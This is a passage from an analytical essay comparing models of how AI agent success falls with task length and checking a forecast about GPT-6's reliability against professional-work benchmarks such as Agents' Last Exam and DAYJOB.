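The disagreement becomes larger at higher success rates. METR's logistic curve has a different shape from Ord's, and the two GPT-5 horizons are enough to reconstruct it. Extending both curves gives:

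| Success rate | Ord's model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

On the logistic curve, each additional nine of reliability takes about 4.1 doublings, or 19 months at the same pace. The last two rows extrapolate from data at much lower success rates, and hardly anyone would give an agent a task that takes a person two seconds. These rows mainly show how quickly the choice of curve starts to matter.

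Several things could explain why the 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's model predicts. The simplest is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and eight hours on the other half. Across all the tasks, its horizons would be 91 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%, almost exactly the same as o3's. Ord's model could then hold for each kind of task but not for the mixture, and at high success rates each extra nine of reliability would again require 3.3 doublings.

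Faulty tasks would have a similar effect. If 10% of the tasks were impossible to pass, the measured 80% horizon would be 0.20 times the measured 50% horizon, even if Ord's model described the other tasks perfectly. That is also close to the ratios for GPT-5 (0.18) and o3 (0.22). Measured success would level off at 90% until someone repaired the test. The 24 faulty tasks in τ-bench make this a realistic worry for agent benchmarks in general.

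Agents can also notice and correct their own mistakes, which the model rules out. If an agent often gets stuck at the start of a task but rarely fails once it gets past that point, its failure rate falls as the task goes on, and it succeeds at long tasks more often than the model predicts from short ones. The horizons of GPT-5 and o3 are compatible with this too, and two points on each curve aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

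The failure rate could also rise during a task, for example if early mistakes make later ones more likely. This alone would make the 80% horizon longer than Ord's model predicts, so it can't explain the figures for GPT-5 and o3. Repeating tasks of different lengths several times each would test these explanations better. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that agents in real use need to succeed consistently across repeated attempts on tasks of varying duration, which single-attempt benchmarks don't measure.

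The rule that doubling the horizon halves the failure rate on short tasks is probably the most useful part of Ord's model for forecasting. It requires only a roughly constant failure rate within each kind of task, but forecasters should check the rule on repeated runs of the tasks they care about. The claim that the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon is much less secure, because the model's equivalent prediction for the 80% horizon already fails.

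### Suleyman's forecast for GPT-6

In 2024 Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would need two more generations before it could reliably act for its users, which at the time meant GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the forecast can now be checked.

Tests of professional work suggest that it was too optimistic. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 long tasks from 55 sub-industries. GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6% of them, and its average score was 73.1%. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9%, or four more tasks.

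Astra did much worse on tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, agents examine a client's records, find problems the client may have overlooked and prepare the tax work. An attempt passes if it scores at least 95% on a grading scheme. Astra passed 4.8% of attempts, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%.

Both tests come from companies that sell data and evaluations to AI developers, which gives them a reason to publish tests that are hard for current models. The pass marks are also strict, so a tax return that fails because of one small omission may still save an accountant hours of work. Even so, an agent that passes fewer than half of its tasks is not reliable enough to leave unsupervised, and the leading rivals were hardly better.

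These jobs may be harder than the actions Suleyman had in mind. He named a model generation but no task or success rate, so his forecast might hold for a short routine task such as booking an appointment, though not for a tax return. Neither test's results show whether Astra passes the same task every time, which is closer to what "reliably" means.

Ord's model predicts a smaller improvement over one generation. About 13 months passed between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which is 2.8 doublings at 4.7 months each. That would cut the failure rate on short tasks about sevenfold, a little less than one nine. A task that GPT-5 completed half the time is one that GPT-6 Astra would complete about 90% of the time. This would be a big improvement for someone who checks the results, though about one attempt in ten would still fail.

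The same calculation gives a testable forecast. If all the tasks in Agents' Last Exam were equally hard and none were faulty, a model that passes 42.6% of them would need 6.4 more doublings to pass 99%. That would take until early 2029 at the cyber pace, about 30 months after Astra's release, or until mid-2030 at METR's original pace.
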